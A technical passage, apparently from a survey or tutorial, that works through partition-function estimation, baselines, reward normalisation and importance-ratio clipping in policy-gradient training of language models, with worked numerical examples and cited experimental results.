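A divergence is never negative, so η log Z is never below the mean. It is never above the highest reward either. When the rewards vary little compared with η, a series expansion gives a simpler form:

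η log Z ≈ mean reward + variance/(2η)

In the two-response example the variance is 0.01, so the approximation is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, close to the true 0.543. As η grows, η log Z falls towards the mean reward. It rises towards the highest reward as η shrinks, and the approximation eventually fails.

Consider a maths problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1, Z = 0.9 + 0.1 · e¹⁰ ≈ 2,204, and nearly all of it comes from the correct answers. This makes η log Z about 0.77, compared with a mean reward of 0.10 and a value of 0.55 from the expansion.

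If the trainer estimates Z from eight samples, none of them is correct in 43% of cases (0.9⁸). Every exponential is then e⁰ = 1, and the estimate of η log Z is 0. That estimate jumps to 0.79 with one correct answer and reaches 0.86 with two. The estimated mean rises more gradually, from 0 to 0.125 to 0.25.

The error is smaller when rewards are win rates. Suppose one response in ten is of a good type that always beats the rest, and responses of the same type tie. The good type then has a win rate of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, and η log Z is 0.73. If eight samples contain no good response, they all tie, so the estimate of η log Z is 0.5. The error is 0.23, compared with 0.77 for right-or-wrong rewards.

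Estimating Z takes far more samples when rewards have no upper limit. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the penalty weight is again 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. This is because the average of exp(10r) depends mainly on responses that score around ten standard deviations above the mean, which no practical sample will contain.

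### Putting the mean reward in its place

In a policy gradient, a poor value of c only adds noise. Some methods need a more accurate value because they use the exact update as a regression target. For each sampled response, they compute the log-ratio given by the exact update, (r − η log Z)/η, and fit log(π/π_t) to it by least squares. They take many gradient steps on samples from the old policy, so once π has moved away from π_t, an error in Z no longer cancels and changes the policy that the regression approaches.

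Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare two versions of the update in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. PMD-part estimates Z from the samples. PMD-mean replaces η log Z with the mean reward, and they report that Moonshot AI used it to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The two versions agree when η is large, but trainers usually prefer a small η because it makes training faster.

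Even with unlimited samples, PMD-mean does not reach the exact target. Xu and colleagues prove that it maximises a different objective:

expected reward − η · KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ/2η) · χ²(π ‖ π_t)

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the old policy's responses, of (π/π_t − 1)². Because it squares the relative change in probability, it penalises large increases heavily. A response that becomes twice as likely contributes 1 before averaging, while one that becomes ten times as likely contributes 81. The constant λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. For right-or-wrong rewards with success rate p, λ/η approaches p(1−p) as η shrinks, so the χ² penalty remains when the KL penalty has almost gone.

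On the maths problem with η = 0.1, the exact step raises the success rate from 10% to 99.96%, while a perfect fit of PMD-mean raises it to about 75%. The two differ mostly in how much they reduce the probability of wrong answers, which the exact step divides by about 2,200 and PMD-mean by about 3.5. On a problem that the policy already solves 90% of the time, PMD-mean divides that probability by about 8,000, so its update becomes less conservative as the policy improves.

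PMD-mean's more cautious update is useful when samples are few. Xu and colleagues estimate the term for each response from the other responses in its group. With one correct answer in eight samples, the PMD-part target lowers the log-probability of each wrong answer by 8.1, while the PMD-mean target lowers it by 1.4. With no correct answers, both targets leave it unchanged. The target for a wrong answer therefore depends on whether the group happened to include a success, and it varies much more under PMD-part. According to their analysis, PMD-part becomes reliable only when the number of samples exceeds roughly 1/p, which for 16 samples means a success rate p above about 6%.

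PMD-mean is cautious in some cases, but for the lone correct answer it sets the same target as the other method, an increase of 10 in log-probability. The exact value is 2.3, and a larger increase would push the total probability above one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PMD-mean sets targets for successes too high, but they show that with enough samples the fitted policy still reaches the right solution, because its probabilities must add up to one.

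The experiments tested the method on mathematics with two Qwen models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each batch had 512 problems with 16 answers each, and the trainer made 16 updates per batch. The main baseline was GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic and compares each reward with the average of its group. Another run used fresh samples for every update. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

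| Method | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO, a later variant of GRPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| Fresh samples for every update | 18.49 | not reported |
| PMD-mean, lowest and highest result across η | 17.55 to 19.58 | 42.55 to 44.01 |

PMD-mean clearly beat GRPO on both models, but on the larger one it tied with GSPO. On the smaller one, the middle of three values of η did worse than the other two, which suggests that differences of about two points may be due to chance. Besides treating Z differently, GRPO differs from PMD-mean by clipping its updates and dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

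Xu and colleagues' training curves for the 7B model include the comparison relevant to Z, between PMD-mean and PMD-part. PMD-mean stayed stable, while PMD-part was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger η, which agrees with their theory. This evidence comes from one small model with right-or-wrong rewards, and the calculation above suggests that PMD-part's errors would be smaller with win rates.

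### The constant one half

Wu and colleagues also fit log-ratios by regression, but they replace η log Z with ½ for every prompt. To justify the number they work out two extreme cases. In the first, each pair of responses has a winner chosen by a fair coin toss. As the number of responses grows, every win rate approaches ½, and so does η log Z. In the second, the judge follows a strict ranking, so the win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and

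Z = η · (e^(1/η) − 1)

With η = 1, this gives η log Z ≈ 0.54, so ½ is a good approximation. But their experiments used η = 0.001 (they write its inverse, 1,000), for which η log Z is about 0.99. They chose ½ because human preferences can be inconsistent, and suggest tuning the constant as an alternative.

This estimate of Z is hard to defend. In the coin-toss case, every response has the same win rate, so the policy has nothing to learn. In the strict-ranking case, the exact step with η = 0.001 raises the probability of only the top 0.7% of responses, while Wu and colleagues' target raises the whole top half. Their target log-ratio for the best response is 500. The exact value is 6.9, which already makes the response a thousand times as likely.

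A better reason to use ½ is that the average win rate in self-play is always one half, so ½ is the mean reward. Subtracting it makes Wu and colleagues' method PMD-mean applied to win rates. The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers any reward between 0 and 1, so within one round it applies here and gives the same hidden chi-squared penalty. The match with PMD-mean is imperfect because Wu and colleagues trained on only the best and worst of five responses, whose win rates need not average ½. Subtracting ½ also helps to explain why such extreme targets did no visible damage. At the start of a round, the gradient of the squared error is a policy gradient with baseline ½. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a single pass over the prompts per round, the policy presumably never came near a log-ratio of 500.

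Wu and colleagues similarly describe their method as a "semi-online" policy gradient. They also concede that a constant reduces variance only if it is close to the true value of η log Z. The table of noise levels suggests that, early in a step, the constant only needs to be close to the mean.

### Learning Z with a network

Another approach is to train a second network to predict log Z from the prompt. It comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use a three-layer network that reads a stored numerical summary of the prompt. They train it together with the policy by minimising

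[log Z_learned(x) + log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − r(x,y)/η]²

At the exact target, with the true Z, this error is zero for every response. Because the network learns from many prompts, an unlucky group of eight samples affects it less than it affects PMD-part. The network also runs quickly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, computing Z for all 40,000 or so training prompts took 0.11 seconds of a 370-second training step.

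What the network learns, however, is close to the mean reward. For any given policy π, the value of log Z_learned that minimises the average error satisfies

η log Z_learned = mean reward + η · KL(π_t ‖ π)

This resembles the earlier formula for the true partition function, except that the divergence is to the current policy π instead of the target π\*. The policy hardly moves in a single update. Kim and colleagues measured the last term during training, and its average over prompts stayed below 0.004. They used η = 0.05. At that value, the true η log Z for a problem with a 10% success rate is 0.88, but the network would output about 0.10.

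Kim and colleagues use the output as a forecast of the policy's accuracy on each problem and train on the problems whose forecast is closest to 50%. They also replay correct answers to the problems whose forecast had the largest error. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks. FlowRL is an earlier GFlowNet method that learns Z but does not use it to choose problems.

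| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 32.1 | 40.1 |

The gains come from choosing and replaying problems, and without the replay the smaller model scored 30.2. FlowRL, which uses the learned Z only as a normaliser, scored below GRPO on both models. In a separate run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing FlowRL's learned Z with an average computed from each group of samples sped up training and raised accuracy. So the group mean, the constant ½ and the learned Z are substitutes with quite different justifications, but all three come out at or near the mean reward.

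### Rewards that make Z computable

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimation problem by replacing a response's reward score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. Z then has the same formula as in Wu and colleagues' strict-ranking case, with β in place of η because the penalty is for diverging from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77 for every prompt.

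The trainer still has to estimate the quantiles by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them. The trainer can do this once, before training, because the reference policy is fixed. Matrenok and colleagues found that scoring more reference responses improved the results. If a reward takes only a few values, as when answers are marked right or wrong, the quantiles are not spread evenly and Z needs a separate estimate.

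On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had an average pass rate of 32.7%, up from 20.9% before training. The best alternative tested was DPO, in which Z cancels between two responses. It reached 30.2%. The lead is modest given the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. The method was not compared with PPO or GRPO, so we can't tell from this result whether knowing Z exactly is better than subtracting a mean.

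If the judge always prefers the higher score, a response's quantile is also its win rate, meaning its chance of beating or tying with a response from the reference policy. The formula therefore also applies to self-play under a judge with a strict ranking, so Z has the same known value at every update even though the opponent and the rewards keep changing. A noisy or inconsistent judge moves the win rates towards ½ and makes Z smaller. At η = 0.1, η log Z is 0.50 and 0.77 in the two extreme cases Wu and colleagues consider, and a real judge should fall between them.

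## Gradient variance and the choice of baseline

Nearly all the constants that trainers subtract in place of η log Z are close to the mean reward. A more accurate baseline usually requires extra responses or an extra network, so whether it is worth using depends on how much noise it can remove. When rewards are win rates, much of the noise comes from the judge's verdicts, and no baseline can remove that part.

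### Why a baseline changes only the noise

Write s(y) for ∇log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more likely. With a baseline b, one sampled response gives the gradient estimate (r(x,y) − b) · s(y). Like the constant c in the previous section, b leaves the expected gradient unchanged because s averages to zero over the policy's responses:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇(1) = 0

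Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline b may be random and may depend on the prompt or on other sampled responses, as long as it is independent of the response y given the prompt. The same argument applies at each token, so the baseline for a token may also depend on the text before it.

A baseline b that depends on the sampled response y can bias the gradient estimate. If b equals the reward of y, every estimate is zero and the policy never changes. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that depends on y can make training converge to a worse policy.

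To find the best baseline, write out the variance of the estimate:

variance = average of (r − b)² · ‖s‖² − ‖true gradient‖²

Only the first term contains b, and it is quadratic in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

b\* = (average of r · ‖s‖²) / (average of ‖s‖²)

The variance-minimizing baseline b\* is an average reward in which each response is weighted by its squared gradient length ‖s‖², which *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) calls the response's energy. Any other baseline b adds (b − b\*)² times the average of ‖s‖² to the variance, so a small error in the baseline increases the variance very little.

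The plain mean reward is the optimal baseline only if reward and squared gradient norm are uncorrelated. Han and Hu doubt that this holds for language models. Longer responses have larger gradients, and response length tends to correlate with reward, so the mean "may be far from optimal".

### One verdict in the 70/30 case

In the earlier case of seventy raters against thirty, with the policy at even odds and the log-odds of a as the parameter, the true gradient is 0.05. The previous section's table of noise levels showed that, with exact win rates, subtracting ½ from the rewards reduces the standard deviation of a single estimate from 0.25 (a variance of 0.0625) to zero.

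But a trainer does not have exact win rates. Suppose it samples one opposing response from the policy and has the judge compare the two responses once, with a coin flip deciding the result if they are identical. The reward is then 1 or 0. The average gradient is still 0.05, but its variance is higher.

| Reward | No baseline | Baseline ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact win rate | 0.0625 | 0 |
| One verdict | 0.1225 | 0.06 |
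| Average of m independent verdicts | 0.0625 + 0.06/m | 0.06/m |

In every row, the baseline removes the noise from the random choice of response, which is 0.0625, but leaves the noise from the comparison. Even with the baseline, it takes 24 verdicts to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient.

When the policy gives responses *a* and *b* equally often, their gradients have the same length, so the mean reward of ½ is the best baseline. If the policy gives *a* 90% of the time, the win rates are 0.52 for *a* and 0.32 for *b*, the gradient is nine times as long for *b* as for *a*, and the best baseline is 0.34. With exact win rates, the variance is 0.0104 without a baseline, 0.0023 with ½, and zero with 0.34. Using one verdict per response instead adds about 0.0199 to each variance. Replacing ½ with 0.34 therefore reduces the total variance from 0.0222 to 0.0199, or by about a tenth.

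In self-play the trainer already knows a good baseline for the prompt, and most of the remaining noise in this example comes from comparisons. Rosset and colleagues are right that policy gradients on win rates can be noisy, but reducing the noise here requires more verdicts or better ones.

One verdict can also score two responses. If the policy generates two responses and the judge compares them, a win for one is a loss for the other. The resulting estimate has a variance of 0.029. Giving each response its own opponent would take two verdicts and give a variance of 0.030. Sharing a verdict does not increase the variance because, when both responses are a or both are b, the error in the verdict pushes them in opposite directions and cancels.

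### Baselines from a group of responses

Most trainers use rewards whose mean they do not know, so they estimate it from several responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each response with the others:

RLOO advantage of response i = rᵢ − mean reward of the other K − 1 responses

The other responses are independent of response i, so this baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. GRPO instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

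GRPO advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean includes rᵢ, which breaks the independence condition but does no harm. Han and Hu show that rᵢ minus the group mean is exactly (K − 1)/K times the RLOO advantage, and the learning rate absorbs this factor. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, is therefore equivalent to RLOO in practice. That division has a larger effect, which a later part of this section explains.

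Estimating the mean from a few responses adds some noise. Han and Hu derive exact variances for a known mean and for one estimated from the group. Applied to the 70/30 case at even odds, with a separate opponent and one verdict for each response, their formulas give these values:

| Responses per prompt | Known baseline of ½ | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0300 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.0204 |
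| 16 | 0.0038 | 0.0040 |

Knowing the mean more than halves the variance with two responses, but makes little difference with sixteen.

If the responses compete with each other instead, their mean win rate is exactly ½, so the group mean is a known baseline. With leave-one-out, the other responses' rewards depend on response i because they include its wins and losses, and the RLOO advantage works out to K/(K − 1) times (rᵢ − ½). This keeps the gradient's direction right but doubles its size when there are two responses, so changing K also changes the effective learning rate.

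ReMax needs only one extra response. The policy generates a greedy response, taking the most probable token at each step, and the trainer uses its reward as the baseline:

ReMax advantage = r(x, y) − r(x, greedy response)

Using the greedy response's score as the baseline also leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the greedy response does not depend on which response the policy sampled. In the example where the policy gives response *a* 90% of the time, the greedy response is *a* and the baseline is 0.52, slightly further from the ideal 0.34 than ½ is. A win-rate version would also need extra verdicts to score the greedy response, while ½ needs none.

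OPO tries to approximate b\*. According to verl's *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline (OPO)* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, the baseline is the group's length-weighted reward:

OPO baseline = (sum of lengthᵢ · rᵢ) / (sum of lengthᵢ)

This matches b\* if the squared gradient length is proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose a response of 300 tokens beats one of 100 tokens. The baseline is then 0.75, so the longer response gets an advantage of 0.25 and the shorter one gets −0.75, instead of 0.5 and −0.5. The longer response has a larger gradient for the same advantage, and the weights partly offset this.

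OPO's baseline also includes the response's own reward, but here the effect varies with the response's share of the group's tokens. If that share is w, the formula multiplies the response's advantage over the others by 1 − w. Long responses therefore get smaller advantages than an unbiased estimate would give. The effect is small in a group of sixteen but considerable in a pair, where the long response above keeps only a quarter of its advantage. OPO also omits the standard deviation and trains only on fresh samples, so a good result for the whole method would not show that the baseline was responsible.

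Several papers from 2026 try to estimate the mean with less computation. According to *BASIS*, the usual options are to train a value model or generate several responses to each prompt, both of which add computation. *BASIS* instead uses one response per prompt and shares information across the batch. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* estimates the mean from the policy's internal states. *V0.5* starts from a general-purpose value model when there are few responses, and supports this with a proof that the baseline's squared error bounds the variance of the gradient.

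These methods are useful where a trainer can score one response by itself, as with a maths problem. Training on win rates requires at least two responses per prompt to score any of them, and the mean win rate is known in advance. The per-prompt savings these papers offer are therefore mostly irrelevant to self-play.

### Learning a baseline for every token

A baseline for the whole prompt gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response wins because of one good paragraph, training also reinforces the weaker ones. A critic can distinguish between them because it predicts the reward from each point in the response. Call its prediction before token t V(t). The change in prediction caused by that token is

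δ(t) = V(t+1) − V(t)

For the last token, the actual reward replaces V(t+1). *Generalised advantage estimation* combines these changes:

advantage(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t+1) + λ² · δ(t+2) + …

This version leaves out the KL penalty. It also leaves out discounting of later rewards, which language model trainers normally do not use. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage relies on later events instead of on the critic's next prediction.

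Suppose a three-token response wins its comparison, so its reward is 1, and the critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4.

| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, leaving the reward minus V(t). The critic is then an ordinary baseline, so even a bad critic does not bias the gradient, but each token's advantage includes all the noise in the final reward. With λ = 0, the advantage of the second token depends entirely on the critic's prediction of 0.4. If that prediction is too low, training makes a good token less likely, and more samples do not correct the error.

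The critic also takes a lot of memory. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that each of PPO's four networks takes about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, or 56 gigabytes in total, not counting the extra memory needed for training. A poor initial critic makes early training noisy, so many trainers initialize the critic with the reward model's weights. A judge that takes two responses together as input is a less natural starting point, because the critic has to predict a win rate from part of a single response.

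### Was the critic worth it?

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models need this reduction in variance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue data, using λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at λ = 1, the setting with the least bias and the most variance, and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argue that gradients are less erratic here than in robotics or games, where training often starts from a random policy, because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their view, reducing the variance is therefore not worth the bias.

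They also compared complete methods. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against reference summaries or the preferred responses in the dialogue dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Source of baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
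| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | Three other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

A moving average, which takes almost no computation, did as well as a learned critic with λ = 1. RLOO did better than both, but it also used more responses per prompt. PPO's results on dialogue look suspiciously poor, because the Llama model trained with it produced responses averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. This run probably went wrong, and better tuning might have prevented it. The 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO therefore probably exaggerates the harm done by a critic.

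Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, report that methods without a critic were less stable than PPO in their experiments on mathematics, code and chat, but they give no measurement of the instability. To reduce it, they multiplied negative rewards by a constant below one, so that training pushed less strongly against bad responses. The final scores were close, however. With four responses per prompt, PPO averaged 52.3% on five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 52.0%.

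Both studies used fixed reward models, and Ahmadian and colleagues limited prompts and responses to a context of 512 tokens. Neither result tells us much about responses with thousands of tokens, where spreading one verdict over the whole text is a bigger problem. Some developers have tried to repair the critic for that setting. Lambert describes a warm-up phase in which the critic learns from scored responses before the policy starts to change. VAPO, a 2025 method for long mathematical reasoning, also trains its critic in advance. (A changing reward creates a further problem for the critic, which the section on moving targets takes up.)

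Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that giving one reward per response produces high-variance gradients, but that dividing a noisy reward among individual tokens amplifies its errors. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, based on how it changes when each sentence is replaced with alternatives. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. With a pairwise judge, each alternative would need new verdicts, which are already the main cost of training on win rates.

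An experiment by Hou and colleagues also gives indirect evidence of how much noise limits training. They trained PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt, increasing the batch in proportion. Most of the improvement came between one response and four, and on one chat benchmark performance fell significantly at sixteen. If gradient noise were the main obstacle, larger batches should have continued to help. Lambert nevertheless calls large batches one of the easiest ways to stabilise RLHF. Both views can be right if increasing the batch helps only up to a certain size.

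### When rewards hardly differ

A gradient can have little noise and still be useless because it is close to zero. This happens when the reward barely distinguishes between the policy's likely responses. Because the average of s is zero, the gradient of the expected reward equals the covariance between r and s, so

‖gradient‖ ≤ √(variance of r) · √(average of ‖s‖²)

If nearly all the policy's responses earn the same reward, the objective is almost flat at that point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that it also stays flat for some time. When the variance of the reward is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

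(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

Reducing the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this lower bound by a factor of ten. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so sampling noise does not cause the slowness. Low variance is desirable in the gradient estimate but not in the reward.

A reward model can therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training slow, if it gives almost identical scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward with higher variance could produce a better policy than the true reward.

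The scale of the rewards complicates this result. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the reward variance by 100 without adding any information, and for exact rewards a larger learning rate would have much the same effect. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise rewards in their experiments. When rewards come from verdicts, rescaling does not solve the problem because it increases the noise as well. If raters prefer a to b by 52 to 48 instead of 70 to 30, and the model is equally likely to produce either, the gradient falls from 0.05 to 0.005, but the noise in one verdict hardly changes. Reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient then takes about 2,500 verdicts instead of 24.

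This is another reason to let the opponent improve with the policy. In the earlier example, the fixed opponent loses almost every comparison. If the policy gives its two responses equally often, the variance of their win rates is about 400 times smaller against that opponent than in self-play. Self-play cannot help when the judge considers the responses equally good, but in that case there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

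### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO seems to offer a simple remedy for small reward differences, because it rescales each group of rewards to the same spread. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle trajectories, shows that GRPO multiplies each group's gradient by 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so differences between responses get more weight when they are smaller.

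Consider two prompts with four responses each, and a judge that returns probabilities.

| Prompt | Win rates | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Near-tie | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

After normalisation, a difference of two percentage points has as much weight in the policy update as one of sixty. Implementations usually add a constant such as 0.0001 to the standard deviation σ to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal, but this has little effect on a near-tie, where σ is about 0.007.

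The harm from dividing by σ depends on the form of the judge's answer. With two responses and a yes-or-no verdict, the advantages are always 1 and −1. If raters are split 52 to 48, repeated verdicts often point in opposite directions, and the average advantage of the better response is only 0.04. If the judge returns the probability 0.52 instead, the better response gets an advantage of 1 every time, just as it would at 0.70. In this case, dividing by σ discards the size of the majority, which a win rate is supposed to measure, and turns any small bias in the judge into a consistent push. Where near-ties are common, it seems safer to leave out the division, as RLOO, Dr. GRPO and OPO do, or to use one standard deviation for the whole batch.

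Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the group's statistics with long-term ones. They assume that the trainer knows which group of users each prompt comes from, and keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for each group of users. A response's advantage is then (r − μ)/σ. In terms of the GRPO advantage, this equals

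(σ_responses/σ_users) · GRPO advantage + (μ_responses − μ_users)/σ_users

where the subscript "responses" refers to the current responses to one prompt, and "users" to the running statistics. The first term undoes the amplification of near-ties, because σ_responses is small when the responses hardly differ. The second is the same for every response to the prompt. It carries almost no information about which response is better and adds noise if the prompt is unusually easy or hard for that group of users. In self-play both means are ½, so the second term disappears and only the long-term standard deviation remains.

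Wang and colleagues tested the method on film recommendations with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given four films to choose from, the model picked the correct one 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% when trained with GRPO. They attribute such gains to protecting minority preferences from the majority. But in their description of GRPO, all responses in a group answer the same prompt from the same user, so the group mean does not mix different users' preferences. A more stable standard deviation could explain some of the improvement. However, the method worked better with ten groups of users than with one, which suggests that separating the users did help.

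### Several rewards at once

Trainers often combine rewards, for example one for correctness and another for format or length. The simplest way is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the resulting advantage follows the rewards that vary most. For uncorrelated rewards, and a large group of responses, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

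σᵢ / (standard deviation of the total)

With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the less variable reward.

Ichihara and colleagues saw this in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. A small Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, replying in simple English instead. One such reply scored 0.99 for readability. Their method normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71 in the two-reward example. An independent judge preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with GRPO.

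Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify a different loss of information in GRPO, which normalises the total reward. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither reward. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. If it earns only one, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, although the difference in totals is twice as large in the first. GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the first case and −0.71 and 0.71 in the second. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

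The NVIDIA team that developed the method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call external tools, using rewards for correctness and format. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

The 0% result suggests that simply dropping the division by σ can fail when there are several rewards. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Dividing the total by σ doesn't change the balance between the two rewards within a group, but it gives more weight to groups whose responses differ only in format. Without that extra weight, the larger correctness rewards probably drowned out the format signal. Scaling both rewards to a similar range beforehand might also have prevented the failure.

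In the mathematics experiments, the second reward was for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% on the AIME competition, compared with 23.1% when trained with GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8% but exceeded the length limit on 91.5% of its responses. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Separate normalisation has a cost of its own, which Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, work out for the control of hybrid trucks. If the designer gives reward i the weight wᵢ, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the effective weight to

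(wᵢ/σᵢ) / (sum of wⱼ/σⱼ)

If two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, normalising them separately gives them effective weights of 25% and 75%. These weights change during training because the spread of each reward depends on the policy. In the truck experiments, separate normalisation made the solutions less responsive to the chosen weights and left the battery outside its permitted range of charge at the end of a trip.

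Whether to normalise rewards separately depends on whether their scales are meaningful. A readability score and a translation score have arbitrary units, so equalising their spread is reasonable. Win rates for helpfulness and safety already share a scale, and a small spread in safety may simply mean that the policy's responses are similarly safe. Dividing by that spread would give trivial safety differences the same influence as large differences in helpfulness. It would also add another source of change to a reward that already changes with the policy.

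## Fresh samples, reused samples and stale samples

Every baseline in the previous section assumes that the responses come from the current policy. This assumption comes from the reverse KL divergence, which averages log π − log π\* over the policy's own responses.

Changing the model's parameters changes both this difference and the mix of responses. Suppose the trainer stores some responses and differentiates only the difference. The target π\* does not depend on the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient, along with the reward. Only ∇log π remains, and it averages to zero over fresh samples. All the information about the reward therefore comes from the changing mix of responses. A policy gradient accounts for this change by multiplying ∇log π by the reward, but the resulting average is correct only for responses sampled from π itself.

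The forward divergence, KL(π\* ‖ π), averages over the target instead, which stays fixed during an update. The trainer can estimate that average from old samples with the weights π\*/π_t = exp(r_t/η)/Z_t, which stay the same as π changes. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) uses weights of this kind for models that generate text by refining all of it over several steps, and reports stable training with up to 24 updates on one batch. However, the trainer has to estimate Z_t again.

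### Importance ratios and clipping

If an older policy μ generated the responses, the trainer can correct for the difference by weighting each response by its *importance ratio*, π/μ:

average over y ~ π of f(y) = average over y ~ μ of [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · f(y)

In the first section's example, samples from an older policy gave an average gradient of 0.1. Weighting the good response by its ratio, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, restores the average to the true 0.25, but the variance of a single estimate is then 0.25, four times that of a fresh sample. Subtracting ½ from the reward removes all the variance from fresh samples in this example, but leaves a variance of 0.035 with old samples because their weights vary.

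PPO computes a ratio for each token, ρ = π(token)/μ(token), and limits its effect. For a token with advantage A, the objective is

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. With the usual ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.2 at sampling and now has 0.3, so that ρ = 1.5. If A = 1, the objective is the smaller of 1.5 and 1.2. The value 1.2 does not depend on the parameters, so the token contributes no gradient.

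| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Raises it, at half strength |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Lowers it, at 1.5 times normal strength |

Clipping does not limit the last case in the table, where a ratio of 10 would give ten times the normal strength.

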